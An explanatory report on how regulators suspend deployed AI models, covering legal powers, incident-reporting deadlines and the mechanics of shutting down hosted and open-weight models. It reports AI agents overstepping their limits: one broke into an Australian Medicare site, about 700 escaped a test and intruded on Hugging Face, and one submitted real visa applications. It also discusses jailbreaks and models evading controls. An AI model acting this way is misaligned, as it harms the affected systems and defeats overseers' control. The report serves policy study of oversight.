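# Emergency suspension of deployed AI models and coordination between regulators across borders

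## What it means to suspend a deployed AI model

Suspending an AI model means temporarily halting its use or supply, usually because an authority thinks it is breaking the law or endangering people. In March 2023 Italy's data-protection regulator, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy through ChatGPT. OpenAI blocked the chatbot for users there, IRIS Legal Observations reported. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control letter about its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic shut off both models for all its customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

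The Italian halt applied only in Italy, while the American one took effect worldwide, even though the letter concerned only foreign nationals. Much of the difference is due to the law each government used, and some is due to how these models are delivered to users.

### What there is to switch off

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) describes a model as a program that takes an input and performs a task, such as predicting a value, sorting items into classes or generating text. Most current models learn from data, which produces a set of weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large model) that determine the program's output for a given input. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. A system, such as ChatGPT, combines a model with whatever makes it usable, like a chat window and content filters. One model can be part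 of many systems, so an order against a single chatbot may leave the same model running in other products.

Several companies may stand between a model and the person using it. Under *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, the provider is whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose model (or has one developed) and puts it on the market under its own name, paid or free. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, such as an insurer that uses one to draft replies to customers. Private, non-professional use does not count. Downstream providers build their own products on a model that may come from another company. If the original provider switches the model off, those products and the deployers' services stop working unless the companies running them can move to another model.

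How far a halt can go depends mostly on where the model's weights are. A hosted model runs on the provider's or a cloud company's servers, and users send it requests over the internet without holding the weights, so the provider can end access centrally. The Italian and American cases both concerned hosted models. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of such models, notes that nobody can recall them after release and that users can get around the built-in safeguards through fine-tuning (further training) or jailbreaking (prompts that get past the safeguards). A regulator could have a dangerous open-weight model's download page taken down, but every existing copy would remain.

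### Suspension, withdrawal, recall, ban and fine

A suspension is a temporary halt to the use of a deployed model, whether an authority orders it or the company chooses it. People use "suspend" and "recall" loosely. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected to "recalling" a commercial model over a narrow jailbreak. This was a suspension, because the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, eighteen days after the government's letter, according to a company notice that the blogger Willison (2026) reproduced.

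Withdrawal and recall are terms from product law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), which governs checks on products already on sale, defines withdrawal as a measure to keep a product in the supply chain from reaching the market, and recall as a measure to get back a product that end users already have. If a toaster catches fire, shops stop selling it (withdrawal) and buyers send it back (recall). A chatbot can't be sent back this way, so the EU AI Act defines recall more broadly, to include taking an AI system out of service or disabling its use. Article 3 of the Act defines both terms for AI systems but not for a model on its own.

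The distinction between withdrawal and recall nearly disappears for a hosted model, because one change at the server turns away new customers and cuts off existing ones. The distinction is sharpest for an open-weight model, which can be withdrawn from distribution but, in practice, cannot be recalled from people who already have copies.

A suspension differs from both a permanent ban and a fine, and European data-protection law treats the three separately. Under Article 58 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an authority may impose a "temporary or definitive limitation including a ban" on the processing of personal data. It may also fine the company "in addition to, or instead of" other measures. So a regulator can suspend a service without fining anyone, or fine the company and leave the service running. A fine punishes a breach and may deter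 the next one, but it does not by itself stop a harm that is under way.

Article 58 also provides milder powers, such as ordering that processing be brought into line with the law by a set date. Regulators can also suspend data flows to a recipient outside the EU. If a model is hosted on servers abroad, this could make the service unusable in Europe without any order against the model itself.

Many suspensions, including the Italian order, are interim measures, meaning binding orders that an authority issues before it has finished investigating, to prevent harm in the meantime.

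### Which authorities can act, and on what question

Italy and the United States each used a statute that predated AI models and seemed to fit. The statute an authority chooses determines what it must establish before it can order anything.

A data-protection authority examines whether a company processes personal data lawfully, including whether it has a legal basis, tells people what it does with their data, keeps the information accurate and protects children. A model's ability to help with a cyberattack is not in itself within the authority's remit. The authority's orders are limited to what the law covers. Clifford Chance's *The Italian Data Protection Authority halts ChatGPT's data processing operations* (2023) points out that the Garante formally barred OpenAI from processing personal data through ChatGPT but did not bar ChatGPT from operating in Italy. In practice, OpenAI could not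 operate ChatGPT there without processing personal data.

Market surveillance authorities are national bodies that check whether products already on sale meet EU product rules and whether their intended or reasonably foreseeable use is liable to harm users' health or safety. EU market surveillance law requires them to take stronger action when a product presents a serious risk, meaning that the likelihood and severity of harm together call for rapid intervention. The AI Act gives these authorities a role in supervising AI systems. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, supervises the providers of general-purpose models. For these models, the Act has a separate concept of systemic risk, which is specific to the most capable models and can spread at scale through the products built on them.

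Online-safety regulators look at what people see on a service. In January 2026 Britain's regulator, Ofcom (2026), opened an investigation into the social network X after reports that people were using its Grok chatbot account to make sexualised images of real people, including children. Ofcom was investigating whether X had taken appropriate steps to protect people in the UK from content that is illegal there. It considered whether Grok was a dangerous model only as evidence about the platform.

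In an update on 3 February, Ofcom (2026) said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service because of the way the Online Safety Act applies to chatbots. The Act does not cover a chatbot that lets users interact only with the chatbot itself, does not search multiple websites or databases for its answers and cannot generate pornography. On the same day, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data-protection regulator, opened its own investigation into X and its sister company xAI, which could include the standalone service. It is examining whether the companies processed personal data lawfully and built in adequate safeguards when developing and using Grok. The gap in the Online Safety Act remained at the end of the year, when the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots*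 (2026) announced a seven-week consultation on closing it.

Export-control authorities regulate who receives a technology, so even a product that works perfectly may need a licence. The law professor Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the US rules cover intangible technology as well as goods, and that releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). The Commerce Department can immediately impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending an "is informed" letter, without the public consultation that a new rule would need. It is far from clear that using a hosted model remotely counts as an export, because the weights stay on the server. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the controls to remote access, which Rozenshtein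 takes as a sign that existing law did not cover it.

National-security officials ask the broadest question, whether a technology or supplier endangers the state, and they often act through another body's powers, as with the Commerce letter of June 2026. They may also give few reasons. Anthropic wrote that the letter contained no specific details of the security concern. National-security measures can also leave the public unaffected. Earlier in 2026, the US government tried to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in a dispute about the Pentagon's own dealings with the company. Rozenshtein considers that label legally dubious and treats it as separate from the export order.

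### Provider, servers and users in different countries

Someone in Milan can send a question to a company's server when the server is in one country and the company is in another. An authority can act only if its law applies to some part of that chain.

European and British law apply mainly on the basis of where users are. Under the European Union's market surveillance rules, a product offered online counts as available on the EU market if the seller directs its activities, by any means, to a member state. *The Online Safety Act* (Woodhouse, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing, explains that Britain's online-safety law covers services that have "links with the UK". The natural remedy under such laws is geoblocking, which cuts off users in one country while the service continues elsewhere. Ofcom says explicitly that the Act does not require platforms to restrict what people in other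 countries can see.

The American order applied to the provider and covered its users according to their nationality, wherever they were. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, according to Rozenshtein, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. Customers in Europe therefore lost access because of a letter from an American government department.

Only the country where a provider is based can therefore order the company to change the service for the whole world. A country that has only users can close its own market, but if the provider ignores the order, the regulator has to rely on others within its jurisdiction. In Britain, a court can require internet providers to block a site, or payment providers and advertisers to stop dealing with it. EU market surveillance authorities can, as a last resort, take comparable measures against websites that offer products presenting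 a serious risk. Such measures work best against a service with one well-known address, and would do much less against a model that people reach through hundreds of other companies' products.

### The course of a suspension

Most of what happens in a suspension falls into five steps:

1. A warning arrives, for instance a data breach, a complaint or a tester's report of a jailbreak.
2. An authority orders a halt, or the provider decides on one itself.
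3. The provider, or a company that carries its service, cuts access.
4. Other regulators react, sometimes with follow-on action against the same model.
5. The authority lifts the halt or makes it permanent.

In Italy, a little under six weeks passed between the data breach on 20 March 2023 and the Garante's acceptance of OpenAI's first fixes on 28 April. The steps do not always happen in sequence. Other authorities may start asking questions while the first halt is still in force, and lifting a halt need not close the case. When the Garante set out the conditions for ChatGPT's return in Garante privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023), it added that its inquiries would continue and might lead to further measures.

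A regulator can also investigate without ordering a halt, as Ofcom did after the warnings about Grok. Within days, before Ofcom had reached even a provisional decision, X announced that it had put measures in place to stop the Grok account from making intimate images of people.

### Acting too late, or halting a safe model

An authority using an emergency power may act too late, leaving a dangerous model open to misuse, or it may halt a safe model and cut off the people who relied on it. Bengio and colleagues call the underlying problem the evidence dilemma. Policymakers have to make decisions about a new technology before there is strong scientific evidence, so they risk either pointless regulation or serious harm without adequate safeguards. In an emergency, they may have only hours or days to learn more.

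Legal systems differ in whether their procedures guard more against a mistaken halt or a late one. Under EU market surveillance law, a company normally gets at least ten working days to respond before an authority issues an order. If the matter is too urgent for that, the authority may act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and review the order promptly. Ofcom has to issue a provisional decision and consider the company's response before making a final one, and it expects investigations to take months. A court can order blocking on an interim basis, though Ofcom describes the legal bar as high and cites the effect on freedom of expression. These rules protect well against a mistaken halt but look slow for a danger that spreads in days. The Garante put more weight on speed. Clifford Chance summed up its approach as stopping the processing first and investigating later,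 and thought this had arguably been an effective way to get companies talking.

The consequences of a mistaken or late suspension also depend on whether the model is hosted or open-weight. A provider can restore a hosted model, so a mistaken suspension deprives users of service for only days or weeks. That temporary loss still matters when a model has hundreds of millions of users, as Anthropic wrote of its own. Suspending an open-weight model too late is a permanent error, because no later order can retrieve the copies already distributed.

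It is often hard to tell which error is being made, even when the facts are known. Anthropic's main argument in June 2026 was that other public models could find the same software flaws as the jailbroken Fable 5, while the government's side described the jailbreak as opening the way to a cyber weapon. Anthropic was arguing about what Bengio and colleagues call marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what existing models already pose. Marginal risk is a fair test of whether halting one model would make anybody safer, but a poorer test of whether that model is safe, since several models on the market could share the same dangerous ability. A regulator who accepted the argument every time could never halt any of them.

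## How regulators learn that a deployed model is dangerous

The company that built a model is usually best placed to notice that something is wrong with it. Developers have the clearest view of their models' capabilities and emerging risks, according to the *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident*, which the Australian prime minister's department led after an OpenAI agent broke into a government website. Several laws therefore require developers to report serious incidents by a deadline. Government testers, outside researchers, other companies and journalists also warn regulators, sometimes about dangers that a developer has missed or kept quiet.

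### Warnings from outside the developer

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test models for dangerous capabilities and look for ways around their safeguards. CAISI was set up inside the Commerce Department, which sent Anthropic the June 2026 letter. Neither was created as a regulator, and both have relied on agreements with companies for access to models before release.

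Their tests have found real flaws. In September 2025 OpenAI said CAISI had found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. An attacker who combined them with a method of hijacking the agent could take over the systems it was using, and this worked in about half of attempts. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report, so nobody had to consider a suspension. A warning like this is good evidence because the testers have already reproduced the problem. However, they can examine only some models, and they may tell the company but no authority with the power to act.

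Outside researchers often find jailbreaks, and some laws give them an official way to report them. California's frontier AI law lets members of the public report incidents to the same state office that developers report to. Under Article 90 of the EU AI Act, a panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level, even if no one has been hurt yet.

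Partner companies see how a model behaves in heavy use, and Article 89 of the Act lets downstream providers complain to the AI Office about the provider whose model they build on. A report from Amazon preceded the US order of June 2026. Rival developers also exchange warnings. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to share information about exploitable flaws, threats and "capabilities of concern". It is unclear how much the companies use this agreement. A regulator should treat a rival's warning with some care, since the rival may gain customers from a halt.

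Press reports are the least orderly way for regulators to learn that a model is dangerous. In 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, complained that the UK government had no central, up-to-date picture of AI incidents and urged it to stop relying on the news to learn about new kinds of harm. Journalists are good at spotting harms that the public can see, such as the sexualised Grok images that Ofcom investigated, but they are much less likely to notice that an unreleased model can break into computer networks.

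### Reporting duties and deadlines

Article 73 of the EU AI Act sets fixed deadlines for reports on high-risk systems, such as those used to screen job applicants. For the most capable general-purpose models, Article 55 requires a report only "without undue delay", but the EU's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) adds specific time limits.

In the United States, California's SB 53 has applied to developers of frontier models since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. On 9 October 2026 a White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, announced that all AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models", as Curi, Caputo and Fried reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (2026).

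| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days after becoming aware | Market surveillance authority where the incident occurred |
| | Death | 10 days | Same |
| | Any other serious incident | 15 days | Same |
| AI Act, Article 55 (models with systemic risk) | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
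| Code of Practice (signatories only) | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after learning of the model's involvement | Same as Article 55 |
| | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Same |
| | Death | 10 days | Same |
| | Other serious harm | 15 days | Same |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| | Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury from such an incident | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
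| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after determining that one occurred | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| US federal requirement, October 2026 | "Incidents involving their models" | "Immediately" | Federal officials, through a process still under design that month |

For high-risk systems, the deadlines in Article 73 are the latest a provider may report an incident. The provider has to report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. This duty depends on the Act's high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026, but the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

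The federal requirement has the weakest legal basis, though it sounds the strictest. The task force called notification "not optional" but cited no statute in its statement and set no deadline in hours. Curi and colleagues add that the statement did not explain how the government would enforce the requirement or punish a company that ignored it. In California, by contrast, a large developer that fails to report can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

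All the numerical deadlines start when the company learns of the incident or decides that one has occurred. A company that monitors its models badly can therefore report months after the event and still meet the deadline.

### Whether a capability that has harmed nobody is reportable

Under most of these laws, it isn't. Article 3 of the AI Act defines a serious incident as a malfunction or other incident that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

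- a person's death or serious harm to health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

If a tester finds that a model can design a dangerous virus before anyone has used it to do so, none of these results has occurred.

California's definition is only slightly wider. It covers theft of or tampering with a model's weights, and loss of control over a model, but only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, such as an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Only one category requires no harm. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to provoke this behavior. New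 York's amended Act largely follows California's definitions. A jailbreak that exposes a dangerous skill, which was the issue in June 2026, would not in itself count under any of these laws.

Regulators can still learn about such a capability from other paperwork. Signatories of the Code of Practice give the AI Office a report on each model's systemic risks and must update it if they have reason to think their case for the model's safety no longer holds. Large developers in California send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These documents come closer to what a regulator needs before an emergency, but they contain the company's own assessment, and summaries sent every few months are too infrequent to give reliable warning.

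The US government's voluntary guidance goes further than the statutes. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes practices that the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published in October. The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator has set. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The guidance also has a category for near misses, which are events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

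Hoefer's example is an Anthropic model that was supposed to practise on a copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them. This definition excludes misbehaviour caused by a jailbreak, because a person is directing the model, but the White House task force also wants to hear about jailbreaks.

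People who design reporting systems disagree about what must be reported. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents but notes that there was no consensus definition of an incident as of July 2025. A supporter of a federal database, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, suggested making reports mandatory for deaths, infrastructure disruption and threats involving chemical, biological or nuclear materials, and voluntary for near misses. A bill introduced in the US House of Representatives on 25 June 2026 would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

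For emergency suspension, a duty to report capabilities seems the most useful, because it gives an authority a chance to act before anyone is hurt. It would also be the hardest to draft, because every new frontier model has some worrying capabilities that its predecessor lacked, and a regulator who received reports on all of them would struggle to pick out the urgent ones.

### The Medicare portal breach

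Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another government body, it turned to the Medicare site and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says the breach happened during internal training and evaluation.

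OpenAI apparently did not notice at the time. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company told no one in Australia for another four weeks. At 2.42 am on 10 September, it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. OpenAI wrote that a model had got into the server and read some internal files, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information.

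The warning then moved slowly through the government. Services Australia's security team found the email about 36 hours later, during a daily sweep of the inbox, and confirmed on 15 September that the vulnerability existed. According to Information Age, the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email, when the breach was already three months old.

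No law clearly required OpenAI to report the breach to Australia. Australian privacy law makes organisations report serious breaches of personal information they hold, and critical-infrastructure law makes operators report attacks on their own systems. Both duties fall mainly on the victim of an intrusion, but OpenAI's software carried out this one. California's definition of a reportable incident required death, injury, a catastrophe or a model deceiving its developer, and nothing OpenAI disclosed fits it. The EU duties concern models on the European market. The White House made its announcement almost four months after the breach.

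Australia's privacy commissioner, Carly Kind, said that AI companies had "potentially largely ignored" how existing cybersecurity rules apply to them, White reported in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. However, PM&C recommended that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which suggests that no suitable reporting duty existed.

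A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. If California's 15-day limit had applied from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. The Code of Practice's five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches would have required a report by 17 August. Neither limit would have reduced the weeks before OpenAI discovered the breach or the nine days the government lost. PM&C found that the government's procedures worked well for malicious cyber activity but were not designed to recognise a new kind of incident, so officials did not consider the wider implications early.

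Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026) reported on 24 September that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had publicly rebuked OpenAI and said an inquiry would look at whether the company could be criminally charged. Within days the government ordered departments to check the security of their outdated computer systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). OpenAI apologised, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee on 6 October that the company should have contacted government officials directly. Staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical counterparts.

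On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. It plans to create an AI safety regulator that could impose "significant penalties" on companies that do not quickly report incidents to it, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). One recommendation is to consider a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. The legislation is due in parliament in 2027. OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the breach, according to a Guardian report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

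### The evidence available on the first day

OpenAI's email to Services Australia contained the company's own short account and an offer of a briefing and supporting evidence. The agency's staff could check the weakness in their own website, which took them until the fourth day. They could not check what the agent had been trying to do, or whether it might do the same elsewhere, because only OpenAI had the agent and the records of its runs. An authority deciding on a suspension would mostly need to know whether the agent might do the same elsewhere.

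A model is easier to examine once it is on sale. If someone reports a jailbreak, government testers can try it on the public service and may know within hours or days whether it works. It is much harder for them to find out how many people have already used the jailbreak, because the provider holds the logs.

Article 73 allows a provider to send an incomplete first report and finish it later. Before telling the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect their evaluation of the causes. Under the Code of Practice, the first report covers what happened, which model was involved and what the company is doing about it. Root-cause analysis can wait for the final report, due within 60 days after the incident is resolved. The federal guidance recommends tamper-resistant logs, which would give investigators better evidence than the company's summary.

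Critics of strict deadlines argue that they produce poor reports. A company that must report within a day or two knows little about the cause, and its lawyers will want it to say less than it knows. It may also report every odd event to be safe, leaving officials to sort through hundreds of trivial notices. Hoefer points out that a candid report, detailing which safeguards failed and when engineers knew, would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. A short deadline makes that problem worse because the company must write its account before it understands its legal exposure.

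The Medicare case is some evidence against this argument. OpenAI reported the breach at least four weeks after recording it, and still sent a brief email to the wrong inbox. One case can't show that a shorter deadline would have produced a better report. The EU allows a rough first report and requires a full one later, which also answers much of the complaint about haste.

Fear of liability is harder to deal with. PM&C recommended that Australia explore ways to support prompt reporting. Bot Mutiny quotes its example of protections for companies that disclose incidents, modelled on existing limits on how the government may use information it receives after a cyberattack. Australia is considering those protections alongside the new criminal offence, so a company would have to weigh both when deciding how much to put in its first report.

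## How access to a model is cut off in practice

To halt a hosted model, a provider has to close every route people use to reach it. Some customers use the provider's own website or app. Others use software that sends requests through the provider's application programming interface (API), and many companies buy access from a cloud firm such as Amazon Web Services (AWS). To close these routes, the provider only has to make the servers refuse requests for the model, not delete it.

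### The steps of a shutdown

Anthropic took a few hours to cut off worldwide access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It received the US government's letter at 5.21 pm Eastern time on 12 June and announced the suspension on its status page at 8.50 pm, according to the monitoring service IsDown's copy of the notice, *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). Willison (2026) could still use Fable 5 at 9.01 pm, and then ran a script that sent the model the word "hi" about once a minute. The replies stopped at 9.59 pm, when the API returned an error message recommending an older model, Opus 4.8.

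That was more than four and a half hours after the letter and more than an hour after the announcement. One customer's log is a good reason for a regulator to test a model before believing that it is off, though it can't show when everyone else lost access.

Anthropic also needed other companies to stop supplying the model. At 9.26 pm AWS announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions (IsDown, *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access*, 2026). GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot, its coding assistant, the same day. Vercel, which gives developers access to many firms' models, told them in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that it did not know if or when Fable 5 would return.

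A company that only forwards requests to the provider's API has little to do, because the provider can refuse them there. A cloud company that runs the model on its own servers has to disable it on those servers. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) suggests that developers set up a direct line to their cloud operators, who could then physically shut down the hardware on request.

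Moving users to an older model is easy if the provider still runs one, but the older model may have the same problem. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.8 could also find the flaws at issue in June. If a dangerous ability is new to the latest model, going back one version removes it. Otherwise, the provider may have to withdraw several versions.

Agents are harder to stop cleanly. An agent calls the model repeatedly as it works, so it halts at the first call that fails, perhaps leaving a database half updated. Its software may instead switch to another model and continue with the same instructions and passwords. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) contrasts an escalator, which anyone can stop by pressing a button, with a process plant, which operators have to shut down in sequence. Perez adds that stopping an agent at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere.

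In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents escaped from an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing its source, but it could only block the agents, not switch them off. OpenAI could have switched them off, but it took four days to trace the intrusion to its own agents. Perez had two language models classify about 1,200 incidents of AI harm, and in roughly 80% of them nobody stopped the system. In the cases involving agents where a stop had been possible, mostly the technical means were missing.

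A shutdown does not remove the code, documents and instructions that the model has already produced and customers have on their computers. The provider's records are worth keeping because they may show who used a jailbreak and for what. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data with Fable 5 for this kind of investigation, so investigators in a longer inquiry would have to preserve the records before they expired. The provider may not hold all of them. For a later version, Fable 5.1, AWS (2026) described a scheme that will let eligible customers keep their data in a cloud environment they control.

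### Measures short of a shutdown

A provider can often restrict a model without switching it off. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, sorted the options into five groups:

- limits on users, such as blocking particular people or serving only an approved list
- limits on usage, such as a cap on requests per hour or on the number of applications
- limits on functions, such as filtering dangerous outputs or preventing customers from fine-tuning the model
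- limits on uses, such as barring high-stakes applications or stopping the model from browsing the web
- shutdown, which ranges from taking the model off the market to cutting the power or destroying the model

In a 2023 proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, O'Brien and colleagues recommended that companies combine measures to suit the danger. The proposal covered only models whose developer controls access. In one of their scenarios, journalists discover that agents built on a model are running a campaign to destabilise a small country. In response, the company cuts the number of requests per hour for everyone except approved safety-critical customers, such as emergency services.

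Limiting access to approved customers doesn't keep attackers out if they can take over those customers' accounts. In another scenario, people use a leaked model to devise attacks on a hosted one faster than its developer can repair the filters. The developer considers keeping its approved customers connected, but concludes that the attackers could hack into their accounts, and shuts everyone out.

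The proposal also requires companies to settle in advance who may order a shutdown. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a model misbehaving while the chief executive is asleep. In this scenario, the head of the security team consults a written plan and shuts the model down without waiting for approval. The researchers also suggest automatic triggers for failures too fast for people to handle, with a manual override for dangers nobody anticipated.

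OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in a survey that it could quickly return to an earlier version of a model worldwide and restrict functions such as tool use. It had already rolled back an update that made GPT-4o too flattering. The Chinese developer Z.ai said it could roll back a model within 12 hours. It also said it had a named incident commander and a round-the-clock duty roster, and had held a live emergency drill in the past year.

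Companies' written policies can be vague about when to cut off access. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one that allows "full market removal" as a last resort, and criticises it for not specifying what would trigger that step. The law doesn't supply these details either. Only seven of the 40 AI governance instruments that Perez surveyed in the United States, Europe and Asia contain binding requirements about stopping, and none fully explains how to coordinate a stop or when operation may resume.

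Milder measures can take longer to prepare than a full shutdown, which is a drawback when an authority is in a hurry. Anthropic shut off Fable 5 in hours but needed more than two weeks to bring it back, although negotiations with the government took up some of that time. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the fix as a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks the reported jailbreak in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. A regulator may therefore have to start with a full shutdown and move to a narrower measure once the provider has built it.

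### Why halts reach too many people or too few

An order may apply to a group whose members the provider can't identify, such as the foreign nationals named in the Commerce letter. The R Street Institute, a think tank that opposed the order, points out that customers registered with an email address and a form that did not ask for nationality. Checking their location would not have helped, because the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States.

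Providers could collect citizenship details in advance. Forrester's *Total Recall*, an analysis for business customers, suggests that Anthropic could then have kept serving Americans. However, the company would also have had to show that its customers and resellers could enforce the same restriction on their own staff and users. A more precise suspension would therefore require many people to hand over more personal data in case a government later wanted to exclude some of them.

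Users can get around geoblocking with a virtual private network (VPN), which sends their traffic through another country so that they appear to be there. Some people in Italy did this to reach ChatGPT in 2023. Anyone who still has access can also pass on the model's answers. How much these workarounds matter depends on the purpose of the order. An imperfect block may achieve most of what a privacy regulator wants, since it keeps out the ordinary users whose data the regulator is protecting. It is much less effective against hackers, who will know how to use a VPN.

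Resellers can add delay because each one that runs its own copy of the model has to act separately, though evidence from June 2026 suggests the delay can be small. AWS posted its notice about half an hour before Anthropic's own API stopped working for Willison, although the notice doesn't show when AWS cut access. When the model returned, Anthropic restored its own products first and promised to re-enable the cloud platforms as quickly as possible. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) found it active on AWS's model service on 1 July, the day of the relaunch. But these were large companies with close ties to Anthropic, and all were trying to comply. A reseller that had its own copy and disagreed with the order could take much longer.

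### Open-weight models

When a model's weights are public, authorities can still turn to several companies. The developer can close its chatbot and remove the official download, and hosting sites can delete their copies of the weights. Cloud companies can stop offering the model as a service. App stores can stop distributing apps built on it, as happened with DeepSeek's app in Italy. These steps would affect many people, because most users don't have enough computing power to run the largest models themselves.

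Anyone who already has a copy of an open-weight model can still run it offline, alter it, rename it or give it to others. The developer can't repair these copies either, because the people who hold them can decline to install an update. Anthropic, by contrast, could put a new classifier in front of every Fable 5 user because all their requests passed through servers that it or its partners ran. If thieves steal the weights of a hosted model, its developer loses this control over the stolen copies. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* notes that in both cases the developer is in effect unable to decommission the systems that others build from the model.

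According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), an AI system is relatively easy to shut down while it runs only in data centres, and much harder once it has spread to personal computers. Authorities would first have to find those computers, which could be effectively impossible.

Developers of open-weight models see local control as an advantage. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Mistral, a French developer, said businesses using its models decide how to fine-tune and deploy them and can build in the safety controls they need. Mistral also argued that open models are a check on a handful of companies deciding what is safe for everyone else. Each customer can then shut down its own copy, but a regulator with an urgent warning would have to reach all those customers separately, probably without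 a complete list of them.

### What happens to customers who depend on a model

O'Brien and colleagues warned that a shutdown could break customers' applications and, in some industries, lead to loss of life or significant economic harm. A hospital that uses a model to summarise patient records, for instance, might have to return the task to staff at short notice. The June suspension did not test this warning. Forrester thought it probably had little impact on businesses because Fable 5 had just come out and most had not yet built it into their products.

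A model that has been on sale for a year would be much harder to remove than one released a few days ago. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft withdrew its early chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew Galactica after three days, before many other services relied on either. They worried that companies would be less willing to withdraw a model once customers depended on it. This makes timing difficult for regulators, because a halt is least disruptive in the first few days, when they know least about the model.

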